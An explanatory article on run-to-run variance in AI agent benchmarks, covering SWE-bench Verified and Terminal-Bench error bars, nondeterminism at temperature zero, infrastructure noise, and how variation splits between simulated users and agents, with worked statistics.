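Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a fifth of the tasks and always gets the same result on the rest. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, the 100 inconsistent ones each add 0.25 to the variance of the number solved, for a total of 25. The standard deviation is therefore 5 tasks, or 1.0 percentage point. In a benchmark of 66 tasks, the same mixture gives a standard deviation of only 1.8 tasks, but that is 2.8 percentage points.

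Averaging scores over several runs divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs. When two agents' scores are equally variable, the difference between them has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of either score, because it includes the variation in both.

### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, KTH Royal Institute of Technology, 2026) reports the largest test of this spread. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. The agent changes the project's code, and automated tests decide whether it has resolved the issue.

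The experiment covered three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and Devstral-2 (a larger coding model from Mistral). Each model ran in two scaffolds (the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym) and at two temperatures (zero and the developer's recommended setting). Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times, for a total of 60,000 task attempts.

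| Model | Scaffold | Average, recommended temperature | SD (points) | Average, temperature 0 | SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 16.4% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 22.3% | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 19.2% | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 63.8% | 1.6 |
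| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 35.4% | 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 points for the steadiest combination and 6.0 for the least steady, Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature zero (60.6% to 66.6%). These gaps describe extremes, though people often quote them as the error in a single score. The best and worst of ten runs are typically about three SDs apart, while two runs picked at random differ by about 1.1 SDs on average, or 1.7 points at the median SD of 1.5.

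Bjarnason and colleagues report that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the spread and sometimes increased it. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a model's output at that setting. The increases may be due to chance, since an SD calculated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. The 1.8-point SD for Qwen3-32B is close to the maximum for independent attempts averaging 22.3%, which they would reach only if every task were equally hard. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

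Bjarnason and colleagues report pass@5 and pass^5 for two of the combinations:

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

DeepSWE-preview solved more than half of the 500 tasks at least once in five attempts, but fewer than a sixth in all five. The difference of 37 points, or about 187 tasks, is the share it solved in some attempts but not others. The standard deviation of its total score, 1.5 points, is consistent with this. The same spread would result if about 225 tasks each had a 50% chance of success and results on the rest never varied.

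The scaffold affects consistency as much as the model does. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that better agents are more consistent, citing Devstral-2's narrower gaps, but with the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature zero, Devstral-2 gained 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, the largest gain of all 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature.

These models are well behind today's best, and SWE-bench Verified is less respected than it was. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 after finding faulty tests or descriptions in most of the problems it audited, along with signs that models had memorised solutions. Neither these faults nor memorisation explains why the same agent's score changes between runs.

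### Two runs that part at token 94

In one pair of runs in the KTH study, a small difference preceded opposite results. The task was to add a method to Paginator, a class in the Django web framework that splits long lists into pages, so that programmers could loop over the pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice in nano-agent at temperature zero, and its reasoning in the two runs was identical for the first 93 tokens.

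The two runs diverged at token 94, one with a plan to search for the Paginator class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory and read more of the surrounding code. The first run had the right file but failed because it put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second found the right place and succeeded.

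The example doesn't prove that the wording at token 94 caused the failure. The agent could have read more of the file before editing it in the first run, and it could still have misplaced the method in the second. To measure the effect of the wording, a researcher would have to restart the agent many times from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates.

Runs also diverge early on nearly all tasks, so early divergence can't by itself explain why some tasks have inconsistent results. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. Runs usually diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory, including on many tasks where every attempt has the same outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variation, but they did not test this. The effect on scores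 is limited in any case, because a task's pass-or-fail results vary most when the agent succeeds half the time.

### How many runs a comparison needs

To find out whether one agent is really better than another on a fixed set of tasks, a tester has to run both several times. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs for each agent as

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / difference)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equal agents to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. The three standard deviations in the table are the lowest, median and highest in the study.

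| Difference to detect | SD 0.7 points | SD 1.5 points | SD 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. At the median SD, detecting a 1-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes 36 runs of each agent, or 36,000 attempts in total. A single run of each agent is enough to detect only large differences.

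A smaller benchmark needs more runs to detect the same difference, so the total number of attempts stays about the same. For the agent with a fifth of its tasks flaky, detecting a 2-point difference takes 4 runs on 500 tasks or about 30 runs on 66 tasks, roughly 2,000 attempts per agent in both cases. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each model five times on their own 100-task benchmark and could not establish that Claude Opus 5.5, at 67.3%, was better than GPT-6 Astra, at 63.7%.

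*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against selecting the best run after seeing the results. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 SDs above the agent's true average. At an SD of 1.5 points, a developer who published only the best run would overstate the agent's score by about 2.3 points on average.

### When half the tasks are flaky

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) found even more flakiness in everyday programming tasks. Their benchmark, released that July, has 16 scenarios based on interviews with programmers and records of real use. Each scenario has two versions, one with a neutral simulated user and one with an irritable one, for a total of 32 test points. An agent passes a point only if it meets every automatic check, such as passing the project's tests or leaving certain files unchanged.

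GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because its results were expected to vary, passed 15 of 32 points in all five runs, failed one in all five and had mixed results on the other 16. Its average pass rate was 72.5%. It passed 97% of the points at least once (pass@5) and 47% every time (pass^5).

Podivilov and colleagues nevertheless describe their benchmark as stable, because its overall quality index had an SD of only 0.94 points. The index averages the pass rate with five scores that language models assign for qualities such as tool use and pleasantness. By the formula above, the pass rate for a single run has an SD of about 6 points, which shrinks to about 1 point in the index because the pass rate is one of six parts. A developer who watched only the index could miss that half the jobs fail in some runs.

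Spread of this size does not always change how agents rank. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, compared three runs of each of eight agents. Hy4-Preview scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% but came first each time. The second-place and last-place agents also stayed the same, and only agents with similar scores swapped positions.

### Error bars on Terminal-Bench

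Terminal-Bench gives agents a command line and technical tasks, such as repairing software or configuring a server. New versions now come out frequently, and its leaderboards show a margin for each score.

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard calls for five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 445 in total, and reports margins of 2.0 to 2.9 points. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 led with 83.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 83.1%. These scores correspond to 371 and 370 successes. The scaffold made a bigger difference, since GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% with a different one.

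Version 4.0, released in August 2026, has 66 harder tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists these scores at the top:

| Model | Score | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | ±3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | ±2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | ±3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | ±3.8 |

The scores are consistent with five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, or 330 in all. Snorkel AI says the margin reflects variation between runs but does not give its confidence level. The margin is too large to be one standard error, because 330 independent attempts averaging 64.8% have a standard error of at most 2.6 points. It is probably a 95% margin, which would mean that Opus 5.5's single-run scores have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Scores would vary as much if Opus 5.5 had a 50% chance of passing each of 22 tasks and always got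 the same result on each of the other 44.

On this reading, the margin of error for the difference between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 is about 4.2 points, so the 3-point lead could easily be due to chance. The 6.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is too large to be easily explained that way.

Error bars on other sites can mean something else. Vals AI, an independent testing company, calculates them for single-run benchmarks from how much results differ between tasks. Some of those differences are due to chance in the model's output, so the bars include that randomness, although Vals AI warns that they do not reflect it. Separating chance from real differences in difficulty requires repeated runs.

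### The machine as part of the test

More runs don't correct an error that affects every run in the same way. Anthropic's 2026 engineering report *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes one such error. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system enforced this amount as a strict limit and stopped any task that exceeded it, even for a moment. Anthropic noticed that its scores did not match those on the official leaderboard, which used a more lenient system.

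Anthropic's engineers ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on the same tasks with six levels of resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit, and infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of attempts.

Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure failures to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that the system had been stopping would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources also let the agent succeed in new ways. On a statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the machine runs out before the agent has written any code. Other models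 write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory, so the limit affects which model scores higher.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic also noticed that scores shifted with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this. It recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

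Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which the best models rarely reach. It also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because all the latest models solved them in all five attempts. Removing tasks like these makes a benchmark better at separating strong models, but it also increases the spread in points, because tasks that models solve only some of the time become a larger share of the total.

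Changes between benchmark versions can matter more than the error bars. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%. On version 4.0, Sol scored 37.3% and Fable 5 scored 44.5%, a lead of 7.2 points. The new limits, the changed tasks and possibly different reasoning settings could all have contributed to the shift. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them in an earlier revision raised scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged.

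### What a 2-point lead shows

The testing company Artificial Analysis more recently ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first on version 4.0, with 67.2%, and Gemini 4 Carbon second, with 65.2%. The scores are consistent with three attempts at each of the 66 tasks, which would make the lead four successes out of 198 attempts. If both models' scores vary as much as Opus 5.5's appear to, two equally good models would differ by at least this much nearly half the time.

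The table shows how often two equal agents' scores would differ by 2 points or more. The 500-task figures use the median SD from the KTH study, and the 66-task figures use the estimate for Opus 5.5.

| Runs of each agent | 500 tasks (SD 1.5 points) | 66 tasks (SD 3.5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 69% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 21% |

A 2-point lead on 500 tasks is therefore good evidence of a real difference on those tasks after ten runs, but only weak evidence after one. Weak evidence is enough for choosing between two agents at the same price, but a researcher who claims that a new method works needs stronger evidence.

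A lead that holds up over many runs may not extend to other tasks. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 is 3.1 points either way, but it would be roughly 10 if it also allowed for the choice of the 66 tasks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this second source of uncertainty by running 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. After allowing for the choice of problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacently ranked models. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margins of error by at most 23%, and by 14% for the typical model.

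The models tested by Zhou and colleagues wrote one program per attempt, without tools, at a low temperature, and about 80% of the problems had the same result all five times. Agents whose results vary on more tasks would gain more from repetition. Mistakenly treating every attempt as a separate task makes the margin of error too narrow for problems in general, but Zhou and colleagues also show that it made the margin for their 99 problems about twice as wide as it should be.

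The margins can also help identify which agent is more dependable. If an agent solves a task with probability p, it succeeds on both of two independent attempts with probability p², which equals p − p(1 − p). Its pass^2 is therefore its average score minus the average of p(1 − p) across tasks. That second average can be calculated from the Terminal-Bench margins if they are 95% margins for variation between runs. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 score within 0.3 points of one another on version 4.0, but their margins imply a pass^2 of about 51%, 50% and 45%. Fable 5.1 appears to spread its successes over more tasks and repeat them less often.

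## Telling apart variation from the agent, the simulated user and the environment

Terminal-Bench tasks have no simulated customer, so when an agent passes one in some runs and fails it in others, the cause is the agent or the machine and tests around it. In customer-service tasks, a second language model plays the customer and can also cause failures. The fix depends on the cause, since training can help an agent that sometimes misreads a clear request but can't help if the simulated customer gave the wrong order number.

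### Where variation enters a trial

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a score as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer, any of which can introduce variation between trials. The table lists the main sources of this variation and separates the simulated user from the rest of the environment.

| Source | What changes between trials | How a tester can hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
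| Sampling of the agent's words | The model picks at random among likely continuations | Temperature zero or a fixed random seed |
| Numerical effects | Rounding depends on which other requests the server is handling | Software whose results don't depend on the other requests |
| Simulated user | It words its request differently, gives details in another order or makes a mistake | A fixed script |
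| Ambiguous instructions | The agent settles on a different reading | Clearer instructions, or a user who answers questions |
| Tools and websites | They time out, return errors or change their content | Simulated or recorded responses |
| Grader | A language model judges the same result differently | A program that compares final states |

An ambiguous instruction is identical in every trial, so it can't cause variation by itself, but it can make the result depend more on the agent's random choices. In OSWorld, the desktop computer benchmark that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used, one instruction is to make Times New Roman the default font. An agent could change the open document in one trial and the program's global settings in the next, and only the second trial would pass.

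Small differences also matter more in long exchanges. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, ran five small open models with ten random seeds each on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls. Scores on single requests were stable, but scores on conversations with several turns deviated by up to about 3%, because an early difference can alter every later call. Changing how the scaffold formatted the conversation history had a larger effect, of 6% to 8%. The format stays the same from trial to trial, so it doesn't make an agent inconsistent, but two laboratories that use different formats can report different scores for the same model.

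### Why temperature zero does not remove randomness

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the token with the highest score, because rounding can change the scores.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates the effect with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. Storing more digits shrinks the differences but does not guarantee identical results.

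The order of addition changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics chips divide up the additions differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on who else is using the server. The same token usually still scores highest, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token.

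Fixing the random seed does not solve this, because it repeats only the model's random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that identical output also requires "batch-invariant" software, which gives the same result for a request regardless of what else is in the batch. Companies that use a model through its developer's servers usually can't choose that software. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the effect of batching as large enough to invalidate benchmark evaluations that ignore it. In the KTH coding experiments, scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the recommended temperature.

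### Splitting the variance between user and agent

One way to separate variation caused by the simulated user from variation caused by the agent is to write several fixed scripts for the user's side of a conversation and run the agent many times on each. Differences between runs of the same script then come from the agent, as long as the environment and grader stay the same, while differences between scripts come from the user's messages.

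Suppose an agent handles one task with four scripts, each equally common among customers. Its average success rate is 0.75.

| Script | Success rate, p | Squared distance from 0.75 | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3025 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.1075 | 0.08 |

The total variance of a success-or-failure result with a 75% success rate is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. It is the sum of the last two averages:

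total variance (0.1875) = variance between scripts (0.1075) + average variance within scripts (0.08)

The simulated user therefore accounts for 57% of the variance and the agent for 43%. The calculation is the same as for the intraclass correlation, with scripts in place of tasks.

The split also shows why using the same customer wording in every trial affects pass^k. If four customers each use a randomly chosen script, the chance that the agent succeeds with all four is 0.75⁴, or 32%. If all four use the same randomly chosen script, the chance is the average of p⁴, or 60%. For the same agent, a benchmark that replayed one script in every trial would on average report almost double the pass^4 of one that let the wording vary.

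In practice, the tester has to estimate the true success rates, and a small number of runs exaggerates the user's share. With five runs per script, the between-script component would average about 0.120 instead of 0.1075, and the within-script component about 0.064 instead of 0.08, because luck makes the scripts look more different than they are. The tester can correct the within-script figure by multiplying it by 5/4, then subtract the excess from the between-script figure.

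Researchers can add a third factor, such as whether the booking tool works, by running every script with both a working tool and a faulty one. Each added factor multiplies the number of runs, and some of the variance may come from a combination of factors. For example, an agent might handle a terse customer or a faulty tool separately but fail when it faces both at once.

### Why fixed scripts stop working

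A scripted customer works only while the agent says what the script's writer expected. Suppose the customer's three messages are a request to return something, the name of the item and "Yes, please go ahead". If the agent asks whether the refund should go to a card or a gift card, the third message does not answer it. If the agent proposes returning the wrong item, the scripted reply is still yes, although a real customer might have corrected the mistake. Scripts are therefore least useful for the agents that most need testing, those whose behaviour varies most, because they depart from the expected conversation soonest.

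*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) analyses a related problem mathematically. Testers sometimes steer a simulated user with a label taken from a recorded conversation, such as "the customer became frustrated". The label describes how the customer reacted to the old agent, but a new agent gives the customer different things to react to. If the mismatch at each turn is at least η, the variance of the evaluation is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1 after T turns. With η = 0.1, this lower bound is 1.6 after 10 turns and 5.7 after 20. The problem would remain even if the simulated user's writing were perfectly realistic. A word-for-word script carries over even more of the old conversation, so it should have this problem at least as badly.

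Testers can avoid some of this by scripting less of what the customer says. The customer's opening message is always valid, because the agent has not yet said anything. Conditional rules, like those that Shi and colleagues wrote for τ-Banking's simulated customers, also stay valid for longer than a fixed script. A tester could replace the four scripts with several sets of rules, but the language model playing the customer would still vary the wording within each set, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that variation to the agent.

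Another option is to save a conversation just before a decision and generate the agent's next message many times from that point. Doing the same with the customer's next message shows how much each side varies at that turn, but not how much that variation affects the final result.

### Variation between and within tasks

Most studies measure the total variation within each task without crossing scripts with agent runs, though some rule out particular sources. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that programs grade against experts' answers. They discarded runs that failed for infrastructure reasons, such as exhausted credit or a dead sandbox. For every task, they also graded the same saved output five times and got identical results,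 which rules out the grader as a source of variation.

The variance of the scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so about 22% of the variation came from differences between runs of the same task. That variation was concentrated in a minority of tasks. Half of the tasks had a standard deviation of 0.007 or less, while those whose scores moved between passing, partial and failing had an average standard deviation of 0.350. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them all five times.

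Sediqin and colleagues repeated the measurement on 50 of the same 87 tasks, with the same configuration. They expected about 13 tasks to change category, but 23 did. They conclude that five runs give only a rough verdict. But chance alone would not often produce so large a gap, so something in the model's servers or the test machines may also have changed between the two measurements.

Their Terminal-Bench 4.0 results also support the earlier inference about Claude Fable 5.1, which was based on its margin of error. Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its first run but failed 21 of them (49%) in at least one other run. The same was true of 13 of 47 tasks (28%) for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11 of 37 (30%) for GPT-6.1 Sol.

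### Changing one source at a time

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for the causes of inconsistency in OSWorld by changing one thing at a time and running each task three times. In the table, the net gain is the number of tasks that became solved on every run minus the number that no longer were. McNemar's test divides the square of the net gain by the number of tasks that changed in either direction, and a result above 3.84 is unlikely to be due to chance.

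| Change | Model | pass^3 before | pass^3 after | Net gain in tasks | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling removed | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | −20 | Yes |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | +20 | Yes |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | +19 | Yes |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% | −10 | No |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% | −20 | Yes |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% | −1 | No |
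| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | +48 | Yes |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | +22 | Yes |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | +9 | No |
| Plans drawn from earlier runs (added to clearer instructions) | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 65.1% | +27 | Yes |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 66.2% | −4 | No |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 38.2% | 42.4% | +15 | No |

To remove random sampling, the researchers set the temperature to zero and used batch-invariant software. If the screens had also been identical, every run of a task should have ended the same way, and pass^3 would have equalled pass^1. But UI-TARS-1.5 had a pass^1 of 29.0% and a pass^3 of 20.5%, a gap almost as large as before. The remaining variation presumably came from differences in what the agents saw, such as a window that was still loading when the agent took a screenshot. Removing randomness can also make an agent repeat a bad choice,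 which may be why Qwen3-VL-8B got worse. Having the agents write one plan and reuse it in every run did not consistently help either.

Clearer instructions produced the largest gain for GPT-5 and also helped Claude. Kimi's total number of successful runs rose significantly by Wilcoxon's test, although few additional tasks became fully reliable. However, the researchers used the grading script to write the clearer instructions, so some of the gain came from fixing the benchmark. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but the faulty grader accepted only three. When the revised instruction asked for three, the agent went from failing all three runs to passing all three. Its earlier failures were consistent, and happened because it did what the original instruction asked.

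Feedback during the task helped more than clearer instructions alone. After a failure, agents could retry up to five times, with either a bare failure message or an explanation from a simulated user. Compared with the bare message, the explanation raised pass^3 from 55.7% to 63.2% for GPT-5, from 66.8% to 70.6% for Claude and from 49.6% to 63.4% for Kimi. Both groups had the same number of retries, so this comparison isolates the value of the information. However, the simulated user knew more than a real one would. For example, when Claude turned off screen dimming, as instructed, the feedback named a different system setting and the exact value that the grader required.

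For the last change in the table, a language model compared successful and failed runs of each task and wrote a plan for the next attempts. GPT-5 clearly improved, which suggests that some of its inconsistency came from choosing different strategies. Claude's results fell after the first round of plans and then mostly recovered.

These experiments show which changes help, but they do not measure how much of the variance comes from each source. The tests without random sampling used smaller models than the others, and a cosmetic change to the desktop is not comparable in size to a rewritten instruction.

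### Mistakes by simulated users

For τ-Banking, Shi and colleagues checked how often the simulated customer was at fault. They picked two conversations at random for each of the 97 tasks, and two annotators with customer-service expertise labelled every customer message. An error counted as critical if it could make even a correct agent fail, such as inventing identity details or giving contradictory requirements. Only four of the 194 conversations contained a critical error.

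The simulated user made critical errors in 2.1% of trials, with a 95% margin of roughly 1% to 5%. The best agent that had to search for documents failed about 75% of its trials, so these errors could explain only a small part of its failures. They would matter more for a very good agent. If critical errors occurred at random and always caused failure, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass^4 of about 92%. At the 12% error rate that τ² reported for its retail tasks, its pass^4 would be 60%.

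Some of the simulated user's errors are easy to prevent. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks, the simulated user broke the rules of the exchange in four of 50 tasks, for instance by giving several approvals at once. After the designers spelled out the order of its actions, it no longer broke the rules in any task.

A simulated user can also be too easily satisfied. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. The customer gave similar approval to an agent that delivered image files and to one that delivered only prompts for making them. Someone who noticed the missing files would probably have asked for them, giving the second agent a chance to recover.

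Counting errors does not measure the simulated user's share of the variance. Even if all four scripts in the worked example were free of errors, the user would still account for 57% of the variance. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users separately from the agent, but it too measures how well they follow instructions rather than how closely they resemble people.

### Swapping the simulated user

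An agent's score can change substantially depending on which model simulates the user. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, tested four agents in three τ² domains with three models playing the user. GLM-4.5-Air completed 57.0% of retail trials when Claude Sonnet 4 played the user and 80.7% when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Scores were highest with Sonnet 5 as the user in all 12 combinations of agent and domain. The agents' ranking changed less than their scores, and in telecom it did not change.

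The effect was smaller in *BizAgentBench*, where the success rate of a Qwen3.8-27B agent varied little across the simulated users tested. The difference may depend on how much the customer has to contribute. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which tests coding agents in conversation with a user, found that GPT-5.5, as the simulated user, revealed its requirements over more turns than Claude Opus 4.7 and inspected the agent's work four to five times as often. Conversations with GPT-5.5 were often 1.5 to 2 times as long, but the agents did better because they had the complete requirements by the end.

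The effect of the simulated user may also depend on the agent. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained one copy of a small agent with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four rounds of training, each copy outscored the other when tested with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 points in one case and 8.8 in the other. The result is tentative because the test used only 34 tasks and one training run per copy. If it holds, a script that is difficult for one agent may be easy for another, and the 57% in the worked example would apply only to the agent that produced it.

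### Comparing simulated users with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. An estimate based on simulated users will therefore probably understate how much of the variation in results comes from the user in real use.

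The resulting error in the success rate can go in either direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carry out τ-bench retail tasks. The success rate measured with simulated users was too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

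Making simulated users more realistic helps in some cases. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) sorts failed τ² conversations by whether the user, the agent or the environment was responsible, then checks whether simulated users fail in the same pattern as human users, who succeeded 61% of the time. When Gemini simulated the user, the paper's method came much closer to that rate than the alternatives did. With Llama, a simulated user with no added persona came closest.

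### Reworded requests and faulty tools

Repeating an identical request leaves out much of the variation that agents meet in use. Rabanser and colleagues tested some of this variation by having GPT-4o write five casual versions of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In separate tests, they injected tool faults, such as timeouts and server errors, and changed the format of dates, times and field names.

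Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy with faulty tools and changed formats, but rewording requests lowered accuracy much more for some models than for others. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents handled technical failures better than a change of phrasing. The drop from rewording occurred mostly on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. On the τ-bench airline tasks, rewording lowered accuracy very little for most of the leading models. They suggest that a misreading does less harm in the airline tasks because the set of tools is limited, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

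The comparison between faults and rewording is uneven. In the procedure that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software selected 20% of calls for a fault, then retried each one up to three times on the agent's behalf, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The chance that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so only about 2% of all calls reached the agent as failures. An agent that made ten calls had about a 19% chance of seeing any fault, whereas every trial in the rewording test used a changed request. At least one published rewording also changed the task by naming Paris, when the original question left the agent to work out the city.

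*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) passed tool errors on to the agent and found that these faults reduced success about as much as changes to the user's requests did. The test had 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two runs per condition. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta reworded the requests and added irrelevant details and corrections. Faults on about 17.5% of tool calls reduced success by 7.5 points for a simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting, and by 10 points for one that also reviewed its own failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the other from 35 of 52.

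Gupta also concludes that rate limits, which temporarily block an agent that makes too many requests, do the most harm. But agents completed 93.75% of trials with rate limits and 98.75% with timeouts, a difference of only four trials out of 80. Both studies support testing with faults and rewording, but neither shows that agents in general tolerate one better than the other.

### Whether user variation should count against the agent

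Suppose script D in the worked example, which succeeds only 20% of the time, comes from a customer who writes in short fragments and gives the order number last. Real customers do this, so the failures should count. The airline can't choose customers who write like scripts A and B, so its agent's success rate on this task is 75%.

Suppose instead that script D contains an order number that the simulated user invented. A correct agent could not complete the original task, so the failures reveal little about the agent's ability. Without script D, the agent's success rate is 93%, its pass^4 rises from 32% to 76%, and the agent accounts for 86% of the remaining variance. The user's share of the original variance is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the conversation to tell them apart.

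When the simulated user invents an order number, a good agent would say that the order doesn't exist and ask the customer to check the number. This should count as a success, but an answer key that still requires the refund marks it as a failure. Real customers also give wrong numbers, which is an argument for counting these runs. But to test how agents handle such mistakes, designers need to write them into the task and grade the right response to them.

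When an instruction is ambiguous, how much of the variation to attribute to the agent depends on whether it could have asked for clarification. In a conversation, an agent that guesses which of two credit cards to charge has made an avoidable mistake, even if it guesses correctly in half of the trials. An OSWorld agent with no one to ask must guess, so its failures partly reflect the instruction. For tool faults, attribution similarly depends on whether the agent could have recovered. An agent should retry after a timeout, but it can't complete a booking if the booking service is down all day.

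Removing faulty trials can also bias the score. A developer who looks for user errors only in failed trials will exclude some failures but keep successes that depended on a user's mistake, such as a customer revealing the answer. Annotators should check both successful and failed trials, preferably without knowing the result. Publishing the score with and without the excluded trials lets a company see how its agent might do with careful customers and how it did with the simulated ones.

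## Why training on final outcomes leaves some attempts failing

Part of the variation between trials comes from the agent itself, and training is the most direct way to reduce it. Reasoning models have already had extensive training that rewards only correct final results. This has raised average success a lot, but agents built on these models still fail some attempts at tasks they can do.

### Average success as the goal

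If a correct result earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward on a task is p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Training therefore maximises pass^1, the average of p over tasks. pass^k is the average of pᵏ, so the same increase in p can change it by a very different amount.

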